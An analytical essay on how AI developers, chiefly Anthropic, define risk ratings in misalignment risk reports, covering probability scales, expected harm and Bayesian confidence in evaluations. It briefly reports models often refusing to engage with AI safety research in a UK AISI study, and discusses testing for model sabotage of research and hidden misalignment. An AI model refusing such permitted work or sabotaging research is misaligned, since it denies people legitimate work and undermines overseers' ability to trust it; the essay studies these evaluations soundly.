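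Dates are easier to state. Anthropic's policy requires each risk report to have a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. The August report barely met this requirement, with a coverage date of July 15, and Anthropic released Opus 5 between that date and publication. The gap was longer for Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) on Opus 4, which came out at the end of October and mostly described the situation up to August 20.

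The coverage date determines which models and evidence the rating takes into account, but neither it nor the policy sets the period over which to count harm from those models. If the risk of a catastrophe is 0.1% a year, it is about 0.025% over the three months until the next report might be due, and about 1% over ten years (1 − 0.999^10). The figure for the same danger can therefore vary about fortyfold depending on the period chosen.

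This calculation assumes that the yearly risk stays the same, which is doubtful when models and their uses change quickly. If the risk started at 0.1% and doubled every year, the total over five years would be about 3%, compared with 0.5% at a constant rate. According to thezvi, the August assessment covers only present models, including how they could make future models misaligned. He would have liked a forecast for future models as well but mostly accepts the choice. For a rating limited to present models, a developer could total the risk over the time until it expects to replace them.

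Sabotage also makes the period harder to define, because the model may act years before the harm occurs. A rating that counted only harm within a year would leave out most of what worries Anthropic. It is better to apply the period to the model's actions and count the resulting harm whenever it occurs.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a developer's models add, given that other developers' models already exist. Anthropic has defined absolute risk, which involves no comparison with competitors, in two ways. In February, Anthropic described it as the risk that the whole industry would impose if every AI developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. In its policy, Anthropic defines it as the risk that remains after its own safeguards.

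The industry-wide and single-company versions of the rating can differ by a factor of roughly the number of developers. If Anthropic's models posed a 0.1% risk by themselves, five similar developers would together pose about 0.5%, provided the risks were independent. The industry-wide version helps readers decide whether a practice would be acceptable as a general standard, but most would expect a company's report on its own models to use the single-company version.

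Marginal risk can be far lower than either, especially for misuse. An attacker who loses access to one company's model may get nearly the same help from another's, so withdrawing the first model prevents little harm. Other companies' models reduce marginal risk less for misalignment. If Anthropic stops using a model that is sabotaging its research, a competitor's model won't do the same damage there. The marginal risk would still be lower if another company's model was likely to cause the catastrophe anyway.

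A developer's marginal risk, meaning the change in total risk if it continues rather than pauses, could even be negative. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world could become less safe. If that is true, a careful developer lowers the total risk by continuing, however dangerous its own models are. This may be a good reason for the developer to continue, but readers would learn almost nothing about the models from a rating based on marginal risk, so the rating should give the absolute risk.

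Anthropic said in February that its overall assessment of each threat would address both absolute and marginal risk, and thezvi praises the August report for covering both. But the February summary gives each threat a single rating without saying which kind of risk it measures. The rating is more naturally read as absolute risk, given what the policy requires. Separate, labelled ratings for absolute and marginal risk would remove the doubt.

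### Probability or expected harm

Suppose one danger has a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people and another has a 0.001% chance of killing 10 million. The second is a thousand times less likely, but its expected harm is 100 deaths (0.00001 × 10,000,000), compared with 10 (0.01 × 1,000) for the first. A developer would therefore rate the first danger higher by probability but lower by expected harm.

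Probability is easier to explain, and an assessor can estimate it without saying how bad the worst case would be. But every event above the chosen size counts the same. Under California's definition, both of these dangers are catastrophes, and the one that could kill 10 million people looks a thousand times less serious.

Expected harm takes size into account and can be added up across dangers. But it needs a common unit for deaths, economic losses and political collapse, and the most extreme outcomes can dominate it. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people has an expected harm of 8,000 deaths, far more than the other two dangers combined. If the assessor changes that guess to one in 10 million, the expected harm falls to 800 deaths, yet hardly any evidence could show which guess is more accurate.

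Expected harm seems the better choice for comparing options because it includes the worst outcomes. A developer publishing a rating should also give the probability that harm will exceed each of two or three stated sizes. Readers could then see whether the rating comes from a fairly likely disaster or a remote chance of an enormous one.

### Comparing February with August

In February, Anthropic mainly argued that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to contribute significantly to a catastrophe, which is closer to rating a probability, although it also discussed the size of the harm. In August, it instead rated the expected catastrophic harm left after safeguards. Several other parts of the definition also changed.

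| | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Mostly the likelihood of a significant contribution | Expected catastrophic harm after safeguards |
| Outcomes that a model might make more likely | "future catastrophic outcomes" | "future significantly harmful outcomes" |
| Main concern about the model | Consistently pursued dangerous goals | Any misaligned computation |
| Innocent mistakes | Included | Excluded |
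| Main models | Opus 4.6 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 |

Of these changes, leaving out mistakes should lower the rating and counting any misaligned computation should raise it. Moving from probability to expected harm could raise or lower it, depending on how much weight Anthropic gives to the worst outcomes. The Next Web described the August rating as "up from very low in February". That is accurate about the label, but it doesn't establish how much the risk rose, or whether it rose at all by the February definition.

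The best argument for treating the ratings as comparable is Anthropic's statement that its August arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". But Anthropic was applying both ratings to the quantity rated in August, so the step from "very low" to "low" within that report doesn't depend on the change of definition, while the comparison with February does. Anthropic could rate Opus 4.6 again under the August definition, just as companies that change their accounting rules often restate the previous year's figures.

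A developer could avoid most of these ambiguities by completing one sentence each time it publishes a rating:

> [Developer] rates the [probability of / expected harm from] [event, with its minimum size] that [models] would add, compared with [a stated alternative world], as [rating]. The rating covers [kinds of behaviour] in [uses] between [start date] and [end date], with current safeguards in place.

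## Setting the boundaries of very low, low and medium

After a developer has said what it is rating, it still has to say where "very low" ends and "low" begins. Research on words for probability suggests that if a developer leaves these terms undefined, readers will disagree widely about what they mean, and the people who chose them may too.

### What people take undefined words to mean

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies warned in a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for senior officials, that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which was much higher than the official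 and his colleagues had assumed. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

The disagreement on the board is more worrying than the misunderstanding with the State Department. The board's members had worked on the text together and agreed on it without noticing that one of them thought an attack four times as likely as another did. A developer's staff could agree on "very low" in the same way. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Kent's colleague Wark surveyed how people understood terms for likelihood and found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about the rest.

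The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, defines "very unlikely" as a probability below 10% and "unlikely" as one below 33%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understood the terms that way. They recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, about 60% of them students, and showed them 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the intended probability and the lowest and highest values that would fit.

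The experiment had four groups. The control group saw only the sentences, and a second group could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. A third group saw the official numerical range beside each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

In the two groups without numbers in the sentences, the median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", more than three times the official maximum for "very unlikely". Double negatives in some of the sentences may partly explain this (it is "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent"). But the result should still concern anyone who relies on readers to tell "very low" from "low".

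The table of definitions helped only a little, raising the share of volunteers whose range for "very unlikely" lay entirely within the IPCC's definition from 4.6% in the control group to 7.5%. Putting numbers in the sentence helped more. The median estimate fell to 17% for "very unlikely" and 24% for "unlikely", and the share of estimates outside the official ranges fell from 53% to 41% across the four main terms. So a developer that defines its ratings in an appendix should expect most readers to miss the definitions, and some readers will misread a rating even with a number printed beside it.

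A much larger study had similar results. Budescu and his colleagues collected almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages (*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, 2016). In every sample, people placed the terms closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and numbers beside the words again improved understanding. Budescu thinks the definitions are partly at fault, because the IPCC's ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are narrower and more extreme than ordinary usage. When his group derived new ranges from how American respondents used the words, British and Australian readers' estimates fell within them about 40% of the time, compared with 26% for the official ranges.

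Developers can't adopt that remedy. People might well call a catastrophe with a 10% probability "very unlikely" in everyday speech, but hardly anyone would accept rating its risk "very low". Developers have to use these words more strictly in a risk report than their readers do, so they have to print the numbers beside them.

These experiments tested the word "unlikely" rather than "low risk", and mostly used statements about the climate. Readers of a report on catastrophic risk might misjudge the intended probability by more or less than the participants did, and might guess too high or too low. The IPCC's guidance cites evidence that people interpret such words differently depending on how bad the consequences would be.

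### Scales that define their words

Many organisations have published definitions. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) notes that these vary greatly and that researchers have tested only a few of them on readers.

US intelligence agencies follow *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), a directive also known as ICD 203, which assigns a percentage range to each of seven terms. The IPCC's scale appears in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) explains the register in which Britain grades emergencies such as floods and pandemics. Local planners use the register's percentages, and Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF Community Risk Matrix*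 (2026) labels them with the same words that appear in AI risk reports.

Safety engineers and regulators work with much smaller probabilities. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets out limits on the yearly risk of death. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels for equipment such as automatic shutdown systems, based on how rarely the equipment fails when needed. Aviation regulators in the US and Europe use "extremely improbable" to describe how rare any failure that would probably destroy an airliner must be.

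| Scale | What it measures | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| ODNI, ICD 203 | Probability of an event or development | "Almost no chance" 1–5%; "very unlikely" 5–20%; "unlikely" 20–45% |
| IPCC | Probability of an outcome | "Exceptionally unlikely" 0–1%; "very unlikely" 0–10%; "unlikely" 0–33% |
| UK National Risk Register | Probability of a bad but plausible scenario, over five years (two for malicious acts) | Level 1 below 0.2%; level 2 0.2–1%; level 3 1–5%; level 4 5–25%; level 5 above 25% |
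| Staffordshire Prepared | Likelihood of a local emergency | "Very low" below 0.2%; "low" 0.2–1%; "medium" 1–5%; "high" 5–25%; "very high" above 25% |
| HSE | One person's yearly risk of death | "Broadly acceptable" below 1 in 1 million; "unacceptable" above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public |
| IEC 61508 | Probability that a rarely used safety function fails when needed | Level 1, 1 in 100 to 1 in 10; level 2, 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100; level 3, 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000; level 4, 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
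| Aviation regulators | Average probability of a failure per flight hour | "Remote", 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000; "extremely remote", 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 10 million; "extremely improbable", 1 in 1 billion or less |

In US intelligence, "very unlikely" covers probabilities up to 20%, a hundred times the upper limit of "very low" in Staffordshire (0.2%). US analysts have no standard term for probabilities below 1%, where most people would hope the risk of an AI catastrophe lies.

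Labels conflict even within the UK's own system. The government's guide gives a future pandemic a likelihood of 5–25% over five years and labels this "High". Professional Security, a trade magazine, reports the same percentage over the same period as "highly unlikely", and Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* quotes that label for several cyberattacks rated 5–25%. According to the news site The Record, the register took the label from a scale that British intelligence analysts use, on which 5–25% is "highly unlikely" and 0–5% is a "remote chance".

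Both labels are reasonable. An event with a 15% chance is unlikely in the ordinary sense, but that chance is high compared with the other emergencies in the register. A developer that rates catastrophic risk as "low" could mean that a catastrophe is improbable, or that the risk is low for its kind. Readers would need a number to know which it meant.

The units of a probability matter as much as the word used to describe it. Suppose one type of failure has a probability of one in a billion per flight hour, which counts as "extremely improbable", and 10,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year. The fleet flies 30 million hours a year, so the chance of at least one such failure in a year is about 3%. In Staffordshire, that figure would be "medium". Similarly, a 1% chance over five years, the period the UK's figures cover, is about 0.2% a year.

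Each percentage also has to refer to a specific scenario. According to a government document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials should describe a "challenging yet plausible" worst case for each risk, so that they don't compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another. An AI developer that rates several threat models on one scale needs a similar rule.

The IPCC and the US agencies both separate probability from confidence in the analysis behind it. The IPCC grades its confidence in a finding from "very low" to "very high", according to how good the evidence is and how far it agrees, and warns its authors against interpreting these grades as probabilities. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Confidence levels also need to be explained. The National Intelligence University lists the flawed October 2002 estimate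 on Iraq's weapons among those that used confidence language without an explanation.

In risk reports, "confidence" more often means the probability that a claim is true, so the IPCC's terms don't apply directly. It is still useful to state the level of risk separately from the uncertainty about it. Anthropic's February rating for novel weapons, for example, was "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", and a reader can't tell whether the uncertainty had already raised the rating.

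### Fixing a boundary by number

The simplest way to set a boundary is to choose a probability and publish it. Anyone can then check an estimate against the boundary, compare two developers that use the same boundary, and notice if a developer moves it. A number also lets developers use the rating in calculations, which matters when they derive it from several claims.

Kent's two attempts at a scale show why it is better to set the numbers before choosing the words. He and a colleague, Max Foster, first collected 11 phrases that seemed to express different degrees of probability and gave each one its odds. They soon decided that their evidence could never justify such fine distinctions. On the second attempt they started with the numbers and settled on five bands, but these still left gaps. "Almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take about 5 points, and "probably not" meant 30%, give or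 take about 10, so no phrase covered a probability of 15%.

Overlapping ranges cause the opposite problem. On the IPCC's scale, a 5% probability is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", because both ranges start at zero. Anthropic's use of "low" is ambiguous in the same way. Budescu recommends ranges that cover the whole scale without overlapping, and developers would do well to use them.

For rare events, it makes sense for each boundary to be a fixed multiple of the one below, as in IEC 61508, where each level is ten times as strict as the last. An assessor may have some idea whether a risk is nearer 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, but probably can't tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 1,100.

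Setting the upper limit of "low" at 1% is arbitrary, and a reader may suspect that the developer chose that limit because its own estimate fell just below it. Even if the choice was honest, two almost identical estimates can get different ratings, and a developer that estimates 1.1% has an incentive to revise its assumptions until it gets 0.9%. The IPCC calls its boundaries "fuzzy", which is sensible when a rating only informs people but awkward when it triggers an obligation. It would be better to keep the boundary sharp and publish the estimate, or its range, beside the rating.

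### Fixing a boundary by the decision it triggers

A developer can instead set each boundary at the point where its response would change. It might release the model with its existing safeguards if the risk is very low, add more safeguards if the risk is low, and stop if the risk is medium until it comes down. HSE's system works roughly this way. Above the upper limit, an activity normally can't continue. Between the limits, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Below the lower limit, HSE does not usually ask for more.

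This gives the boundary a reason for being where it is, and the reason can sometimes produce a number. An additional safeguard is worth its cost if

probability of catastrophe × share of that probability the safeguard removes × loss in a catastrophe > cost of the safeguard

Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and would halve the yearly probability of a catastrophe that would do $100 billion in damage (invented figures). The safeguard is worth its cost if the yearly probability without it exceeds 0.1%, since 0.001 × 0.5 × $100 billion is $50 million. In this example, 0.1% a year would be a principled upper limit for "very low" risk.

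If the loss were $1 trillion, the boundary would fall to 0.01%. Aviation regulators also require worse failures to be rarer. A major failure may be "remote", but a hazardous one must be "extremely remote" and a catastrophic one "extremely improbable". A developer that rates probability alone therefore can't sensibly use the same boundaries for an event that kills 50 people and one that kills 50 million.

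The main weakness of this method is that the release decision can determine the risk rating, instead of the rating informing the decision. If "medium" means "we would not release this model", a company that has already decided to release the model has to call the risk "low" or "very low". Marginal risk can also distort the rating, because a developer that would release a dangerous model because competitors' models are worse would have to call its risk "low".

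Decision rules also change more often than the meaning of a risk level should. If a company found a cheaper safeguard, the safeguard would be worth using at a lower probability, and the boundary would move even though the models were no more dangerous.

### Fixing a boundary by comparison

Most people have no intuitive sense of a probability of 1 in 10,000. A developer could help them by saying that "low" ends where the risk exceeds that of a familiar danger, such as a major industrial accident or a natural pandemic.

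Aviation regulators used a comparison of this kind to arrive at one in a billion. Serious accidents from operational and airframe causes had happened about once per million flight hours, and failures in the aircraft's systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one such accident per 10 million hours from all systems together. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 potentially catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which left one in a billion per flight hour for each. This derivation explains the figure and allows critics to dispute each step.

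AI developers have no such accident record, so they would have to borrow a comparison from another field, and their choice could justify almost any rating. Anthropic already compares the harm from novel weapons with that of COVID-19. Suppose it also used pandemics as a benchmark for probability, and called the risk "low" if an AI catastrophe was no more likely than the next pandemic. The UK government estimates the chance of a pandemic at 5–25% over five years, or roughly 1% to 6% a year. "Low" would then include a 1-in-20 chance of catastrophe every year.

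The comparison would also hide a difference in consent. HSE tolerates ten times as much risk for workers as for members of the public, partly because workers accept it in return for a wage. Most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm have no such agreement with the developer. A familiar danger also isn't necessarily acceptable, since governments spend a great deal trying to make pandemics less likely.

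For disasters, a more suitable comparison is the limit HSE proposed in the same document for single major industrial activities. An accident killing 50 or more people would count as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeded 1 in 5,000 (0.02%) a year. Such an accident is close in size to a catastrophe under California's SB 53, so the limit gives at least a rough idea of what a cautious regulator has demanded elsewhere.

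The three methods work best together. Tying the boundary to a decision gives a reason for where it is placed, stating it as a number makes it possible to check, and comparing it with a familiar risk shows whether it is out of line with what society accepts from other industries. A developer who can use only one method should use the number, because the other two are hard to apply consistently until someone converts them into a probability.

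### Proposals for AI

The best-known argument about numerical limits for AI is in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung. They compare capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which state, in terms of likelihood and severity, how much risk is too much. They consider risk thresholds more principled, since risk is what people ultimately care about, but harder to evaluate reliably.

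As a compromise, they propose that a company set risk thresholds, use them to set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. They say risk thresholds could play a more direct part if the estimates improve, and argue that regulators, not companies, are ultimately the right people to set them.

This is good advice about decisions, but it isn't a reason to leave a rating undefined. A company that calls its risk "low" has already published a risk estimate. An estimate too unreliable to compare with a number is also too unreliable to support a rating of "very low".

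The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with parts of the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires developers of the most capable models to define measurable "systemic risk tiers" for each major danger, including loss of control over a model. Developers must define the tiers in terms of the model's capabilities, and may also include its behavioural tendencies or an estimate of the risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Developers must also explain how they will use the tiers, with a safety margin, to decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, they must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model.

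So the code specifies the decision, but the company sets the boundary. The code's tiers are also closer to capability thresholds than to risk ratings. The code calls for estimates of the probability and severity of harm, but developers can express these in words, as a matrix or as a probability distribution. Two companies could follow it and both report "moderate" risk while having different probabilities in mind.

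SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has tried to supply the missing numbers. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Campos, Papadatos and colleagues propose that a developer first state how much risk it will tolerate, preferably as a probability and a severity over a period of time. The developer would then translate this into a measurable capability level that signals danger and a measurable strength of safeguards that it must have in place by the time a model reaches that level. This is similar to what Koessler and colleagues recommend, with safeguards added.

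SaferAI and its collaborators went further in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which contains nine models of how criminals or states might use AI in cyberattacks. Each model divides an attack into steps and estimates four quantities, which combine roughly as follows:

yearly harm = number of attackers × attacks per attacker per year × probability of success × harm per successful attack

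Human experts, and language models playing the role of experts, estimated how a given score on two tests of hacking ability would change each quantity. The researchers then ran thousands of simulations using values drawn from the experts' ranges, which produced a spread of possible harm instead of a single figure. With a defined boundary between "low" and "medium" risk, an assessor could report the share of simulations on each side, such as 70% "low" and 30% "medium".

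The weak point is the link between test scores and real-world outcomes, which remains a matter of judgement however many simulations follow. For cybercrime, the experts can at least start from a long record of attacks and losses, but for sabotage by a misaligned model, almost every quantity would be a guess. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) requires less of the evidence. It adapts methods from nuclear power and aerospace, and has assessors place likelihood and severity in bands and document their assumptions. This seems about as much as a misalignment assessment can support at present.

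### Whether numbers claim too much precision

The usual objection is that nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, and that "0.4%" would make a guess look like a measurement. Kent heard the same complaint from colleagues he called "poets", one of whom accused him of trying to give language a "bogus precision". Budescu notes that most people prefer words to numbers for this reason.

The objection that numbers imply false precision is fair against a figure like 0.4%, but much weaker against a band from 0.1% to 1%. By giving a band, the developer openly acknowledges that the estimate could be wrong by a factor of several and still deserve the same rating. If "low" is left undefined, each reader will supply a meaning, often a fairly specific one, and assume the developer asserted it. Kent's board never claimed any precision for "serious possibility", and people ended up with definite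 but different odds in mind. A developer who gives a wide band with stated ends therefore claims less than one who uses the undefined word, because the band rules out only what the developer is prepared to rule out.

An assessor who feels unable to commit even to a tenfold band can give a wider one, such as "between very low and medium", which is more informative than "low" if the estimate really extends that far. Under the IPCC's guidance, authors give a probability only when they can support one. As the evidence weakens, they fall back to a range, an order of magnitude or just an account of the evidence. Kent similarly reserved "possible", with no adjective, for events whose odds nobody could estimate. Risk reports have no equivalent, so a developer that can choose only from "very low", "low", "medium" and "high" has to express ignorance as a level of risk.

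People who have worked with defined scales also make a more practical complaint. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, calls the ICD 203 scale "restrictive and cumbersome" and describes debates over "likely" versus "very likely" that would have made no difference to the customer. The contributor says analysts are "quite unlikely (yes, less than 30 percent of the time)" to use the standards. This somewhat undermines the argument, because the writer evidently felt that "quite unlikely" needed a number to make it clear. The complaint also applies less to a company that publishes a long report every few months than to an analyst on the telephone.

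US intelligence has also experimented with percentages. In January 1976, according to a history published by the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency printed percentages in two of its major product lines to show how probable its judgements were. Today's scale is a compromise, since analysts write the word and the directive gives the range. Budescu's experiments support printing the word and the range together in a risk report.

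Putting numbers on the risk levels makes it possible to check whether the claims, with the probabilities that the developer gives them, actually lead to the rating. Another common argument for numbers, that forecasts can be compared with outcomes, is weak here. Weather forecasters can improve this way because it rains often enough, but nobody can test a rating of catastrophic risk like this. If the true yearly probability were 0.1%, the chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe would be 99.5%. If it were 1%, the chance would still be 95%, so five years without a catastrophe would barely distinguish "very low" from "medium".

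### An illustrative scale

thezvi's remark that nobody has strictly defined the levels remains true of Anthropic's reports, so any figures for them have to be invented. The scale below is an invention for illustration. It applies to the probability, in one year, that the models under assessment cause a catastrophe of a stated minimum size, with their safeguards in place. The last column shows what each level would amount to over ten years if the yearly probability stayed the same.

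| Rating | Yearly probability (invented) | Probability over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Under 0.1% | Under about 1% |
| Low | 0.1% to just under 1% | About 1% to 10% |
| Medium | 1% to just under 10% | About 10% to 65% |
| High | 10% or more | About 65% or more |

The levels don't overlap, and each boundary is ten times the one before. A risk on a boundary gets the worse rating, so an estimate of exactly 0.1% is "low". A developer whose estimate runs from 0.05% to 0.5% would have to write "very low to low" or explain why it chose one level.

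A risk can be "very low" on this scale and still be unacceptable. HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 people is 0.02% a year, which is a fifth of the way up the "very low" band, so a developer could get the best rating for a risk that HSE would call intolerable at a chemical plant. The case for a stricter limit is even stronger for much larger catastrophes. Anthropic's phrase "very low but not negligible" implies a lower level, so a developer that uses it should also set a boundary for "negligible", perhaps at 0.01% or lower.

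## Judging how much confidence each claim deserves

If a developer defines "very low" risk as a yearly probability below 0.1%, it can't tell whether its risk is below that threshold by judging its claims only in words such as "unlikely". Someone has to examine the evidence for each claim and give a numerical estimate of how confident they are that the claim is true.

Confidence in a claim is easy to confuse with a probability stated in the claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sun and is right 19 times in 20. The forecast is about the weather, while the 95% describes how far to trust the forecaster. Similarly, an assessor might be 70% confident that the yearly probability of a catastrophe is below 0.1%, and 95% confident of the weaker claim that it is below 1%. A developer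 can therefore often choose between a better risk rating with less confidence and a worse rating with more, and readers need to know which it chose.

### From evidence to a probability

Assurance 2.0 is a method for building and checking safety cases, developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Their 2025 paper *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* divides the step from evidence to claim in two. A "measured" claim describes what the evidence is, for example that software tests reached a specified level of coverage. A "useful" claim describes what the evidence means, for example that the software contains no unreachable code. An assessor can be almost certain of the measured claim and still doubt the useful one. For an AI model, the measured claim might be that assessors found no sabotage in 1,000 simulated tasks, and the useful claim that the model won't sabotage real work.

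The confidence that matters is the probability of the useful claim given the evidence, but a high figure doesn't prove that the evidence is any good. An assessor who was 95% confident before seeing the evidence and 96% confident afterwards has learned very little from it. Assurance 2.0 therefore also measures how much the evidence contributed. One way is to subtract the earlier probability from the later one. Another, named after the statistician I. J. Good, compares how likely the evidence would be in each case:

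weight of evidence = log (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

If the evidence is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the evidence has no weight.

This explains how a reviewer can accept a conclusion but reject the case for it. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate to establish this and relied partly on later evidence. Assurance 2.0 sets no fixed threshold for how much weight is enough. Barrett and colleagues think the threshold probably must depend on how dangerous the system is.

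### What "we looked and found nothing" is worth

Many claims about AI models rest on a search that came up empty. How far an empty search should reassure anyone depends on its sensitivity, the chance that it would have detected the problem if the problem existed. If the search never raises a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives

remaining probability = p × (1 − d) ÷ [p × (1 − d) + (1 − p)]

where p is the probability of the problem before the search and d is the sensitivity.

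Imagine 1,000 models, of which 20 (2%) have a serious hidden problem. A search with 80% sensitivity catches 16 of the 20 and misses 4. It clears 984 models, so a cleared model has a 4 in 984 chance of having the problem, or about 0.4%. A search with 30% sensitivity catches 6 and misses 14, so the chance is 14 in 994, or about 1.4%. For a cleared model, assessors using either search could truthfully report that they had looked and found nothing.

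| Probability before the search | After a clean result, 30% sensitivity | 80% sensitivity | 95% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.35% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 7.2% | 2.2% | 0.6% |

These are probabilities that the problem exists, not that it causes a catastrophe, so an assessor still has to allow for the size of the harm and the safeguards. By Good's measure, a clean result is five times as likely from a sound model as from a flawed one when the sensitivity is 80%, but only 1.4 times as likely when it is 30%.

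The obvious way to estimate sensitivity is to plant known problems and count how many the assessors find. If they find 16 out of 20, the best estimate is 80%, but with so few trials the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. A 2% prior probability of a real problem would then fall to between 0.9% and 0.1% if the assessors found nothing. Planted problems may also be easier to find than real ones. Anthropic's researchers found misbehaviour easy to spot in models they had deliberately trained to misbehave widely, which is reassuring only if a natural problem would be about as conspicuous.

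Sensitivity also depends on how much of the relevant material the search covers. Anthropic at first missed the fourth incident in its cybersecurity evaluations because it had relied on an agentic search (one carried out by an AI model), which overlooked the set of transcripts containing that incident. If incidents are spread evenly, a search that covers only three quarters of the records has a sensitivity of at most 75%, even if it detects every incident in the records it covers.

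The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a null result of this kind. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab, and found no confirmed instance. Two of the models, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, often refused to engage with safety-related research. Refusals may matter for other reasons, but they leave no finished work to check for sabotage, so the null result covers fewer cases than were tested.

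There is no agreed figure for the sensitivity of such tests. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes evaluations for signs of misalignment as "still nascent", and METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 mainly over the sensitivity of the company's alignment assessment. An assessor who can't decide between two values can average them. If 30% and 80% seem equally likely, the average is 55%, and a clean result only roughly halves the probability of misalignment, from a prior of 2% to about 0.9%.

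The prior needs as much scrutiny as the test. In its February report, Anthropic argued separately for its prior expectations about the model and for the results of the alignment assessment, as Bayes' rule requires. But it based the prior partly on experience with earlier models, some of which came from similar assessments. If those assessments were less sensitive than Anthropic thought, the prior is too low and the assumed sensitivity is too high, and both errors understate the risk. With a prior of 10% and a sensitivity of 30%, the remaining probability is 7.2%, about 18 times the figure for a prior of 2% and a sensitivity of 80%.

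Repeating a search helps only if the new search can find what the old one missed. Two searches with 80% sensitivity that fail independently would together miss 4% of problems, and would reduce a 2% prior probability of a problem to about 0.08%. If the second search misses exactly the same problems as the first, the probability stays at about 0.4%, where the first search left it. Barrett and colleagues make the same point more generally: additional evidence adds most when it would be surprising if the claim were false. Inspecting a model's internals may therefore add more to a set of behavioural tests than running another set would.

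The same evidence can also support some claims much better than others. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic wrote that its evidence gave "strong reassurance" against harm that would require long, highly reliable and undetected work, but less reassurance against other routes to harm. It makes sense to estimate a probability for each route separately, because a single figure for "dangerous misalignment" would overstate the risk from some routes and understate it from others.

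### Looking for reasons to doubt a claim

Bayes' rule can't account for a doubt that nobody has thought of. Assurance 2.0 therefore requires assessors to look for defeaters before anyone calculates a probability. Defeaters are specific reasons to doubt a claim, its evidence or a step of the argument. For the claim that a model won't sabotage research, a confirmed case of sabotage would be a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence that the claim is false. An error in recording the test results would be an undermining defeater, because it makes the evidence less reliable. Simulated tasks that were too unlike real research would be an undercutting defeater, because even accurate results would not support the claim.

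Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an argument about AI and cyberattacks, taken from a published template for an inability argument (a case that a system can't do the harm in question). Its top-level claim is that "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two claims support it: that the system would give attackers no meaningful extra help with conventional attacks even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

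Nobody can test a system's ability to carry out attacks that nobody has imagined, so the template relies on noticing new attacks after release. Barrett and colleagues filled in this part with hypothetical details. The company would detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days, allowing one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for the shutdown. This part of the case depends on how quickly people respond, so it is no longer really an argument from inability.

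Assessors first build the positive case and check that each conclusion follows from the claims below it, including "side-claims" that state assumptions, such as that the three steps happen without delays in between. They then look for defeaters and try to resolve them. Finally, they decide whether they can accept the doubts that remain. They aim for an "indefeasible" justification, meaning that no credible new information would change the decision.

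For example, new types of attack (without AI) have gone unnoticed for weeks, which is a defeater for the claim of detection within a day. Similarly, evidence that decision-makers under commercial pressure don't follow the protocol undermines the assumption that a successful shutdown drill is representative of a real emergency. Assessors can refute a defeater, change the system or the argument to deal with it, or accept a minor remaining doubt after assessing its risk. Until they do one of these, the claim and everything that depends on it count as unsupported.

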